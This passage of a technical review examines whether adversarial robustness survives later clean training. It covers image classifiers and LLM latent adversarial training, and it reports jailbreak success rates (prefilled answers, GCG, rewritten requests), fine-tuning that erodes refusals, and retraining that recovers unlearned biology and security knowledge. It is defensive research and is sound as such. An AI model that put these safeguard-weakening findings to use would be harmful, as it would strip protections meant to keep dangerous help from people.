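To reduce forgetting, Wang and Ding save a copy of the network every 20 epochs. They penalise the current network when its predictions on adversarial images differ from those of the saved copies. A copy counts for more on images where it gives the correct class a high probability, so the network learns less from the copies' mistakes. On CIFAR-10, this raised a small ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.70% to 51.63%.

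Less forgetting may not be the main reason for the improvement. For a larger network, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.00% to 54.31%, while simply averaging the network's weights during training raised it to 53.76%. The method also nearly eliminated the late decline in robustness from overfitting. All of these runs used adversarial training throughout, but the same penalty could be useful in clean training too. The saved copies would come from the adversarial phase, and the penalty could compare predictions on clean pictures to avoid computing an attack. However, matching a robust network's predictions on clean pictures might not preserve its robustness, so an experimenter would still need to test the new network under attack.

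## Evidence from language models

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so someone attacking a language model can add or replace tokens but can't change one slightly. Researchers who want small perturbations therefore apply them to the model's activations, the internal values it computes from the text. Robustness here means that the model keeps a trained behaviour, usually refusing harmful requests, even when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make it comply.

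When the perturbations stop, the training data also usually changes more for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier can continue training on the same pictures without the attack, but people who download a language model usually fine-tune it on new text with no harmful requests, so the examples of refusing disappear along with the perturbations. This is closer to moving a robust image network to a new task than to continuing its training on unperturbed versions of the same pictures.

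### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, trained models to refuse while an attack perturbed their activations. Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmless answer y (a refusal) and a harmful answer ỹ. If f turns the request into activations and g turns those into probabilities for the answer, the two parts of the method are roughly:

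$$\delta^{\star}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)\qquad\quad \min_\theta\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^{\star}),\,y\big)$$

Training first uses PGD to find a perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer more likely. PGD perturbs four layers at once, only at the positions of the request's tokens, with a separate limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length in each layer. The optimiser then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. To keep the model useful, training also includes ordinary conversations, either as extra examples or through a penalty on changes to the model's predictions for them. The perturbations are applied only during training, and the finished model is tested with text.

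The PGD attack on images raises the loss on the correct label, whereas this attack pushes the model toward a particular bad answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried an untargeted version, which did about as well as the targeted one against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The results for each of the two fine-tuned versions are averages over three training runs. The model in the last column also received adversarial training on its activations and token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

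| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Opening words of the answer supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-guided text search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, higher is better) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

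The middle column is the right baseline for retention because it shows how much resistance the model gets from refusal training without perturbations. The perturbations helped only under attack, not on plain requests, and they slightly reduced the model's general knowledge. The true attack success rates may be lower, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes counted by the automatic grader were false positives.

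Researchers are still developing adversarial training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), for example, proposes a more efficient version for classifiers built on language models.

### Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals in models that never had adversarial training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded more often against Llama-2 and Mistral models after fine-tuning on school mathematics, film reviews or code. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose datasets also partly undid safety training.

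Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models in *TamperBench*, including a Llama-3-8B model with latent adversarial training. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary text from books, then scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a more compliant, specific and convincing answer. Harmfulness generally rose, with little loss of ability. The undefended Llama-3-8B averaged 0.35 after this fine-tuning, and the same model with a defence called contrastive representation learning averaged 0.26.

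Hossain and colleagues describe only that defence and one other as partly successful, so latent adversarial training evidently gave no clear protection across their tests. After deliberately harmful fine-tuning, the undefended model's average refusal score was 0.10, where 1 means refusing every request. Models defended with latent adversarial training or one of three other defences scored between about 0.09 and 0.13.

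These figures overstate the damage a typical user would cause. For each model and type of fine-tuning, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 training settings and reported the one that produced the most harmful answers, among those that lowered a general knowledge score by no more than a tenth. That suits a study of worst cases, but a user who fine-tunes a model once has no reason to choose the worst setting.

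The tests also didn't measure whether adversarial robustness lasted. After the harmless fine-tuning, the models answered plain harmful requests, but latent adversarial training had never improved on refusal training for those requests. A model could keep refusing plain requests while losing its resistance to jailbreaks, or lose some of both. None of these experiments isolated the effect of the perturbations. To do that, an experimenter would continue refusal training on the same requests with the latent attack switched off, then run new jailbreaks on the resulting model and on a baseline model that had only refusal training.

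### Relearning suppressed knowledge

Other measurements concern unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues made models forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, with and without latent adversarial training, and then briefly retrained them on the forgotten material. On average, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original when unlearning had not included latent adversarial training, and 59.9% when it had.

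The amount of suppression that remained varied with the unlearning method. With one method, accuracy on four-choice biology questions recovered from 37.4% to 63.0%, slightly above the original model's 62.5%, so no suppression remained. With latent adversarial training added, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 55.4%.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found the opposite ranking on Llama-3-8B, whose original accuracy on such questions was 70%. They compared an unlearning method called RMU with the same method plus latent adversarial training, before and after the strongest of six attacks on the model's weights or activations:

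| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after the strongest attack | Share of suppression remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 0.30 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 64% | 0.16 |

The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, because the models and attacks differed and each row describes a single checkpoint. Together they give little reason to expect latent adversarial training to make suppression reliably more durable. Retraining on forgotten material is also a harsher test than clean training, because it directly rewards the model for recovering that material. Clean training of an image classifier may reward fragile patterns, but it never directly rewards the network for misclassifying perturbed images.

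### A hysteresis test in preference training

The jailbreak results above concern adversarial robustness, and the unlearning results are closely related. The remaining results are analogies. They suggest something about how long the effects of earlier training last, but they do not concern resistance to hostile inputs.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested for hysteresis in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). The loss for a pair is:

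$$L=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π_ref is the same probability under a fixed reference model, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer.

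In the standard derivation, β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a larger β should keep the final model closer to it. Pollanen instead treats a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, although a later passage suggests that staying close to the reference may dominate at high β. Either description can fit a short run. The push on h has strength βσ(−βh), so with a larger β it starts stronger but weakens sooner as h grows. When h is zero, the push is 0.010 for β = 0.02 and 0.005 for β = 0.01. When h reaches 100, it is about 0.0024 for the larger β and 0.0027 for the smaller one.

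Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, along two paths that both ended at β = 0.01. Path A was 200 steps at β = 0.01. Path B was 200 steps at β = 0.02, followed by 200 at β = 0.01. Pollanen ran both paths with five random seeds. The scores compare the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers to a few fixed questions, so a positive score means that the model gives the right answers higher probability.

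| Score | Path A | Path B | p-value, paired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format (following rules for the output) | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims by the user | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Path B was worse on all three for every seed. Pollanen concludes that training at the higher β did damage that persisted after β came down.

Path B also trained for twice as long, so the extra steps, rather than the higher β, may have lowered its logic score. Pollanen notes that Path B did worse despite the extra steps, but extra preference training can easily harm abilities that the preferences don't reward. A third path with 400 steps at β = 0.01 would distinguish the two explanations.

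The statistics are also weaker than the first p-value suggests. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the signs of the differences and their order by size, gave p = 0.0625 for logic. That is the lowest two-sided value possible with five pairs, because all five differences have the same sign in 2 of the 32 possible sign patterns. The test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effect. The t-test can reach it, but only by assuming that the differences are roughly normally distributed, which is hard to check with five of them. Because three scores were tested, the simplest correction for multiple tests would also lower the threshold to about 0.017, and none of the three passes.

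The logic score averages only three questions and varies a lot between runs. In a separate sweep over many values of β, a single run with Path A's settings scored +0.04, compared with the five-seed average of +0.29. The experiment suggests that the path matters, but it can't show that a temporary change in β was the cause.

### Early exposure to the data

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) ran better-controlled experiments to test whether a capability lasts longer if the model is trained on the relevant data early. They trained models with 135 million and one billion parameters in three stages: first on general web text, then on a smaller collection such as writing about music, and finally on something else, such as chemistry. In some runs, they mixed part of the second-stage data into the first stage.

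When the second stage ran until the loss stopped improving, the amount of music data in the first stage made almost no difference to the small model's loss on music text immediately afterward. But after the chemistry training, the model had forgotten less if it had seen more music data in the first stage.

Part of this benefit could come from seeing more music data. Feng and colleagues therefore ran another comparison, in which they divided one pass over the music data between the first two stages. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the best result immediately afterward, but moving some of it to the first stage gave the best result after the chemistry training.

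They also varied the training settings widely and compared the best trade-offs between remembering the old data and learning the new. For the small model, early exposure improved these trade-offs in all four combinations of datasets. For the larger model, it helped when the second stage used music or a modern mixture of instructions and answers, but made no noticeable difference with FLAN, an older instruction dataset. Using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, in the second stage improved the trade-offs further at both sizes.

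Feng and colleagues explain the benefit with a two-layer linear network. Some patterns occur only in the music data, and a pattern whose strength in the network is exactly zero can't start to grow in the second stage. Without early exposure, the network has to fit the music data by altering patterns that music shares with other text, and chemistry training then overwrites them. If a fraction α of the first-stage data is music, a music-only pattern of strength s in the music data has strength αs in that stage, which can be enough for the network to learn it. Chemistry text doesn't activate that pattern, so its gradient is zero and the pattern survives. The weights of the two-weight model likewise stayed in place when their gradient under clean training was zero.

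The researchers also looked for the effect in OLMo-2-7B, a public model with seven billion parameters. After chemistry training, the model forgot about a quarter as much on instruction examples that had been familiar before instruction training as on unfamiliar ones, even when its loss on the two groups had been similar just before the chemistry training. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not vary what the model saw early in training, and familiar examples may be easier to remember for other reasons.

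O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give a stronger example of the first stage's importance in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data after filtering out text related to potentially dangerous biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such text, more than ten times as long as existing safeguards added after pretraining. But they had to learn the material from scratch, whereas a model with a later safeguard already has the knowledge and can use it again once the safeguard fails. The result is therefore better evidence about how long ignorance lasts than about how long a trained behaviour lasts.

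Image classifiers trained on perturbations only late in training matched the robust accuracy of those trained on them throughout. But the early-exposure result suggests that the classifiers trained on perturbations throughout might keep more of their robustness during later clean training. Fine-tuning both kinds on the same clean images would test this.

### The learning rate of the later training

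The learning rate of later training can also affect whether a behaviour survives. A simple experiment with Qwen-235B, a language model with 235 billion parameters, shows this. The prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise, and the model initially did so. Researchers then fine-tuned it only on prompts with the flag at 0 and answers that mentioned elephants. Those answers followed the instruction, so nothing in the training penalised the model for mentioning cats when the flag was 1.

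At a high learning rate, the model soon mentioned elephants regardless of the flag. At rates 6 to 30 times lower, it often kept obeying the flag for many more training steps than the difference in rates would seem to explain. If the high rate removed the behaviour in 100 steps, for example, one might expect a rate ten times lower to need about 1,000. In several tasks of this kind, six times the expected number of steps did not remove the behaviour, and in some, even fifty times the expected number did not.

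In many of the tasks, the high rate also damaged the model's ability to do mathematics or follow instructions, though a small amount of further training often restored most of the lost performance. The high rate had apparently suppressed these abilities rather than erased them, and it may have done the same to the behaviour that disappeared.

This is a fairly close analogy for adversarial robustness, because clean training doesn't directly penalise robustness either. For Qwen-235B, a few large steps changed the behaviour more than many small ones with a greater summed learning rate, which makes that sum a less reliable way to compare experiments. The clean fine-tuning by Zhu and colleagues, which left most of the robustness in place, had both a small sum and a low rate at every step. A longer run at the same low rate might therefore also leave the robustness mostly intact, while a short run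 at a high rate might remove it. Two clean runs from the same robust checkpoint, with equal summed learning rates but different rates per step, would show whether image classifiers behave the same way.

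## What such results show about path dependence, and how to report them

A switch experiment measures robust accuracy after some amount of clean training. Whether the result is evidence of path dependence depends on how path dependence is defined and on what else could explain the result.

### Two meanings of path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post by Hebbar and Hubinger, defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. The post is about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If path dependence is high, developers could check a model's goals halfway through training, while the model is still simple enough to inspect, and expect the result to hold for the finished model. If it is low, later training might reorganise the model and invalidate the check.

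Hebbar and Hubinger divide path dependence into eight questions, several of which are relevant to robustness. They ask how much training runs differ across random seeds, and how much a small early intervention, such as a little adversarial training, changes the final model. They also ask whether circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, persist once they form. They hypothesize that the answers are correlated, but take no position on how path dependent current networks are.

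One of their worries is that adversarial training in the middle of a run might build only "shallow patches". These would have little connection to the model's main computation, and later training would erase them. The post doesn't test this, and it is more about harmful behaviour than misclassified pictures.

In the comments, two readers disagreed about what counts as path dependence. One was willing to bet that most current architectures have almost none, because training results are so replicable. The other cited the network that kept a different decision boundary after a temporary L1 penalty, and added that even if only one random starting point in 10¹⁵ led to some outcome, a simple intervention could produce it. Picking one possibility out of 10¹⁵ takes only about 50 yes-or-no choices, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵. The first reader agreed that this was probably possible but wouldn't call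 it path dependence, because the path hardly matters in ordinary training runs.

They disagreed mostly about what "path dependence" means, and a switch experiment can measure it in both senses. Suppose ten networks trained only on clean pictures, each from a different seed, all score 0% under attack. Ten others, trained adversarially at first and then for a long time on the same clean pictures, all score 20%. Seeds make no difference within either group, so there is no path dependence in the narrow sense. The 20-point gap between the groups is path dependence in the broad sense, which is what retention measures. A paper that reports both the spread within each group and the gap between them lets readers apply either definition.

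Another commenter pointed out that some training processes are probably highly path dependent and others aren't. This view fits the evidence on robustness better than a single answer for all neural networks would.

### Why robustness might remain

Robustness may last because clean training holds the network near a robust solution. In Hebbar and Hubinger's description, further training would then bring the weights back after a small nudge. Without weight decay, the two-weight model keeps all its robustness because clean training doesn't move its weights away from the robust solution, but further training wouldn't undo a nudge. If someone moves the weights from (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.1), the clean loss is still zero, so they stay there, and the worst-case output drops from 0.5 to 0.475. Small disturbances could therefore add up.

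An experimenter could try this on an image classifier by adding a little random noise to its robust weights and then continuing clean training. Clean training will also repair ordinary mistakes that the noise caused, so the test should count only images whose unattacked versions the network classified correctly throughout.

Robustness can also last because the gradients have almost vanished, as they had for the linear classifier with large weights. Something similar can happen in a deep network. If a ReLU neuron's input is below its threshold on every training picture, the neuron receives no gradient and the loss can't change it.

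Mutlu tested this explanation on the pairs of networks that had learned the digits in opposite orders, replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU in some pairs. LeakyReLU keeps a small slope below the threshold. After 50,000 updates of shared training, the difference score for paired networks' features was 0.155 with ReLU and 0.115 with LeakyReLU. The score was lower with LeakyReLU in all five pairs, but a paired t-test gave p = 0.097, and most of the difference between features remained. Blocked gradients may therefore explain part of the lasting effect.

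A low learning rate or a short run can preserve robustness just because the weights haven't moved far. Raising the rate and training for longer would test this, but robustness can look flat over a long run while it is still declining. The linear classifier with large weights would appear to have reached a plateau on any plot of its 176,000 clean steps, although it was slowly losing its whole advantage. Its gradient was only about 0.00005 when the attack stopped. Recording the size of the gradient and how far the weights have moved would help distinguish a stable solution from one that is still changing very slowly.

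### Why robustness might disappear

If robustness disappears during clean training, and the attack and controls are sound, then the earlier adversarial training did not make it permanent under those conditions. Other effects of that training may remain.

Whether the effects of earlier training show up can depend on the test. After 10,000 updates of shared training, Mutlu froze the features of 20 pairs of digit networks and trained new final layers on them. With 50 labelled pictures per digit, the networks that had learned 0–4 first were 0.58 points more accurate on average. With 500, the gap was only 0.09 points.

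Some effects may appear only after more training, as the benefit of early music data did in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Similarly, a network that scores zero under attack could have kept something from its adversarial training that might show only when it trains on perturbed pictures again.

Losing robustness also doesn't prove that adversarial training had built a shallow patch. In the two-weight model, the robust solution is the entire model, yet weight decay erases it. But a shallow patch might survive any amount of training that never activates it, just as the chemistry text left the music-only patterns unchanged. Testing whether robustness is shallow requires locating it in the network. Bakiskan and colleagues removed most of the robustness by resetting and retraining only the first convolution, so it was not just a patch near the output.

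### The cases side by side

The table compares what happened after different training pressures stopped. Percentages are robust accuracies unless the row says otherwise.

| What stopped | Did the data change? | Weights trained afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations (Zhu and colleagues) | No | All | 52.66%, from 53.63% |
| Perturbations (Shafahi and colleagues) | No | All, with a light feature penalty | 21.83%, from 22.76% |
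| Perturbations (Bakiskan and colleagues) | No | Final layer, after a reset | 45.05%, from 48.38% |
| Perturbations (Bakiskan and colleagues) | No | Second group onward, after a reset | 1.43%, from 48.38% |
| Perturbations (Shafahi and colleagues) | New pictures and classes | All, with almost no penalty | 0.61%, against 17.70% with frozen features |
| Perturbations (Nern and colleagues) | New pictures and classes | All | 3.9%, against 42.2% with frozen features |
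| Warping, replaced by per-pixel perturbations (Dai and colleagues) | No | All | 11.17% under warping, from 54.5% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (Zhou and colleagues) | No | All | Little of the benefit |
| Weight decay (Golatkar and colleagues) | No | All | Nearly all the benefit |
| Blur (Achille and colleagues) | Blurred pictures became sharp | All | Up to three times the usual error |
| Higher β in preference training (Pollanen) | No | Small added matrices | Lower scores, but after twice as many steps |

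Every large loss of adversarial robustness in the table followed some change besides the end of the perturbations, such as new pictures, reset weights or a different attack. The warping result is consistent with Dai and colleagues' report that fine-tuning only on a new attack usually caused rapid loss of robustness to the previous one.

We can't yet conclude that stopping the perturbations is harmless by itself, because the table has no case of training all the weights on the same clean pictures at a high learning rate without a penalty. In the two cases where researchers continued training every layer on the same pictures, they also used a low learning rate or a feature penalty.

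Results for the other pressures are mixed, so they don't settle the question. The benefit of weight decay lasted after it was turned off, while most of the benefit of sharpness-aware minimisation disappeared. The table omits late-only experiments, such as those of Gupta and colleagues, because their runs end with the perturbations still on.

### Controls and settings

A switch experiment needs an always-adversarial branch because robustness can fall even while the perturbations continue. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the most robust checkpoint of a ResNet-18 with the last one. The network classified some test images correctly under a PGD-20 attack at the most robust checkpoint but not at the last, although it still classified them correctly without an attack. The same happened with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training.

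The clean-only network should match the others in everything but the perturbations. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) is a good example. Seven copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, started from the same public checkpoint and trained on the same billion tokens in the same order for 1,908 steps. One copy trained normally, while the other six also trained on perturbed token embeddings. Comparing those six with the normally trained copy, instead of the original checkpoint, separates the effect of the perturbations from that of training on a billion more tokens.

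Elimadi measured robustness by how much a ten-step attack raised the loss. The increase was 1.642 for the normally trained copy and 0.362 for the most robust one. To guard against gradient masking, Elimadi accepted a candidate only if its losses under a single-step attack and the ten-step attack were within 0.10 of each other. Four of the six candidates passed.

This experiment doesn't measure whether robustness lasts, because the perturbations never stopped. A second phase could measure this by training both copies on the same new text without perturbations. If the attack then raised the robust copy's loss by 1.002 and still raised the other copy's by 1.642, half of the robust copy's 1.28 advantage would remain.

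Basic training settings can easily produce differences larger than the effect under study. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the settings behind 21 published methods and found three different values of weight decay. They then adversarially trained the same Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each value:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
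|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Weight decay changed accuracy under PGD by about seven points but clean accuracy by less than half a point. Someone comparing published robust networks trained with different settings could mistake the effect of weight decay for an effect of the perturbation schedule, even if the networks had the same clean accuracy. On a ResNet-18, replacing the usual optimiser with Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 44.04%. Any test of a different weight decay or optimiser should therefore change it in every branch.

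Pang and colleagues also show why the final test needs a strong attack. In one comparison, they weakened the perturbations by ending the training attack early. Accuracy fell from 48.51% to 46.04% under AutoAttack but only from 53.58% to 53.22% under PGD-10, so testing with PGD-10 alone would have missed most of the drop.

The learning-rate schedule needs similar care when the experiment compares several switching points. The standard schedule for one of Zhou and colleagues' networks lowers the rate at epochs 80 and 120. They removed the second drop so that late switches wouldn't happen at a lower rate than early ones. The branches should also run for the same number of steps. Matching them on computing time instead would give the clean branch about nine times as many weight updates.

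Each seed should cover the entire training history, because runs that repeat only the clean phase from one robust checkpoint all share the same adversarial training. Suppose the difference between the two branches varies across seeds with a standard deviation of half a point. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is about ±1.2 points, which is too wide to detect a one-point loss reliably. Five seeds narrow it to about ±0.6 points.

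### Stating what the data support

"Clean training preserves adversarial robustness" is too broad a summary of the CIFAR-100 experiment of Shafahi and colleagues. A claim that their data support would be:

*One adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network was fine-tuned on clean versions of its training pictures for 20,000 iterations, with every layer trainable for the last 10,000 and a feature penalty of λ = 0.00005. Clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.71%. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy went from 22.76% to 23.44% under PGD-20 and from 23.16% to 22.94% under the Carlini–Wagner loss.*

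The longer version mentions the penalty, so readers won't assume that clean training alone had this effect. It also gives the length of training, which matters because 10,000 iterations with 128 images each are only about 26 passes through the data. Mutlu similarly cautions that "persistence through 50,000 updates is not permanence".

Mutlu also avoids claiming hysteresis in its classical sense, which can imply a repeatable loop. To look for such a loop in robustness, an experimenter could raise the training perturbation budget in steps from zero to 8/255, lower it again, and repeat the cycle. There would be a loop if the network were consistently more robust at 4/255 on the way down than on the way up, after equal training at each step.

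### Null results

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that nothing changed. In Mutlu's tests with new final layers, 100 labelled pictures per digit gave a gap of 0.29 points between the two training orders, which wasn't significant (p = 0.131). But the 90% confidence interval extended to about 0.60 points, beyond the 0.5-point margin that Mutlu had set in advance for treating two networks as practically equivalent. With 500 pictures per digit, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.22 points, within that margin, so only this second result supports the conclusion that the networks performed about equally well.

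Before running the experiment, researchers should choose the smallest loss of robustness that would matter. They should only claim that robustness lasted if the confidence interval excludes a loss that large. If they find no loss but the interval includes one that large, the result is inconclusive, and they should report the interval so that readers can see how large a loss remains possible.

The opposite null result, that no robustness remains, is also limited by the number of images tested. If an attack succeeds on all 10,000 test images, true accuracy under that attack is probably below 0.03%. With 100 images, it could be as high as 3%.

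### Why the best checkpoint gives a biased answer

Papers on adversarial training, such as Pang and colleagues', often report the most robust checkpoint. That makes sense for comparing training recipes, because a user can stop training at that point. The choice of checkpoint also matters a great deal. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* reports that with early stopping alone, ordinary PGD training had a robust error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES.

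A researcher measuring retention needs the robust accuracy at the end of training, rather than at the most robust checkpoint. In the fine-tuning runs of Li and colleagues, for example, robust accuracy peaked early and then fell by more than half. The peak is useful for deciding when to stop training.

Choosing the highest score also exaggerates robustness even when robustness isn't changing. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally robust, but their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest will be about 0.9 points above the true value on average, which is nearly as large as the whole loss in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

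Choosing the most robust checkpoint as the starting point for clean training makes the later loss of robustness look larger, while choosing the most robust one afterwards makes it look smaller. Researchers can avoid both biases by fixing the switching point and the final step in advance, and by plotting every checkpoint in between. If they have to select a checkpoint, they should use separate validation images and apply the same rule to every branch.
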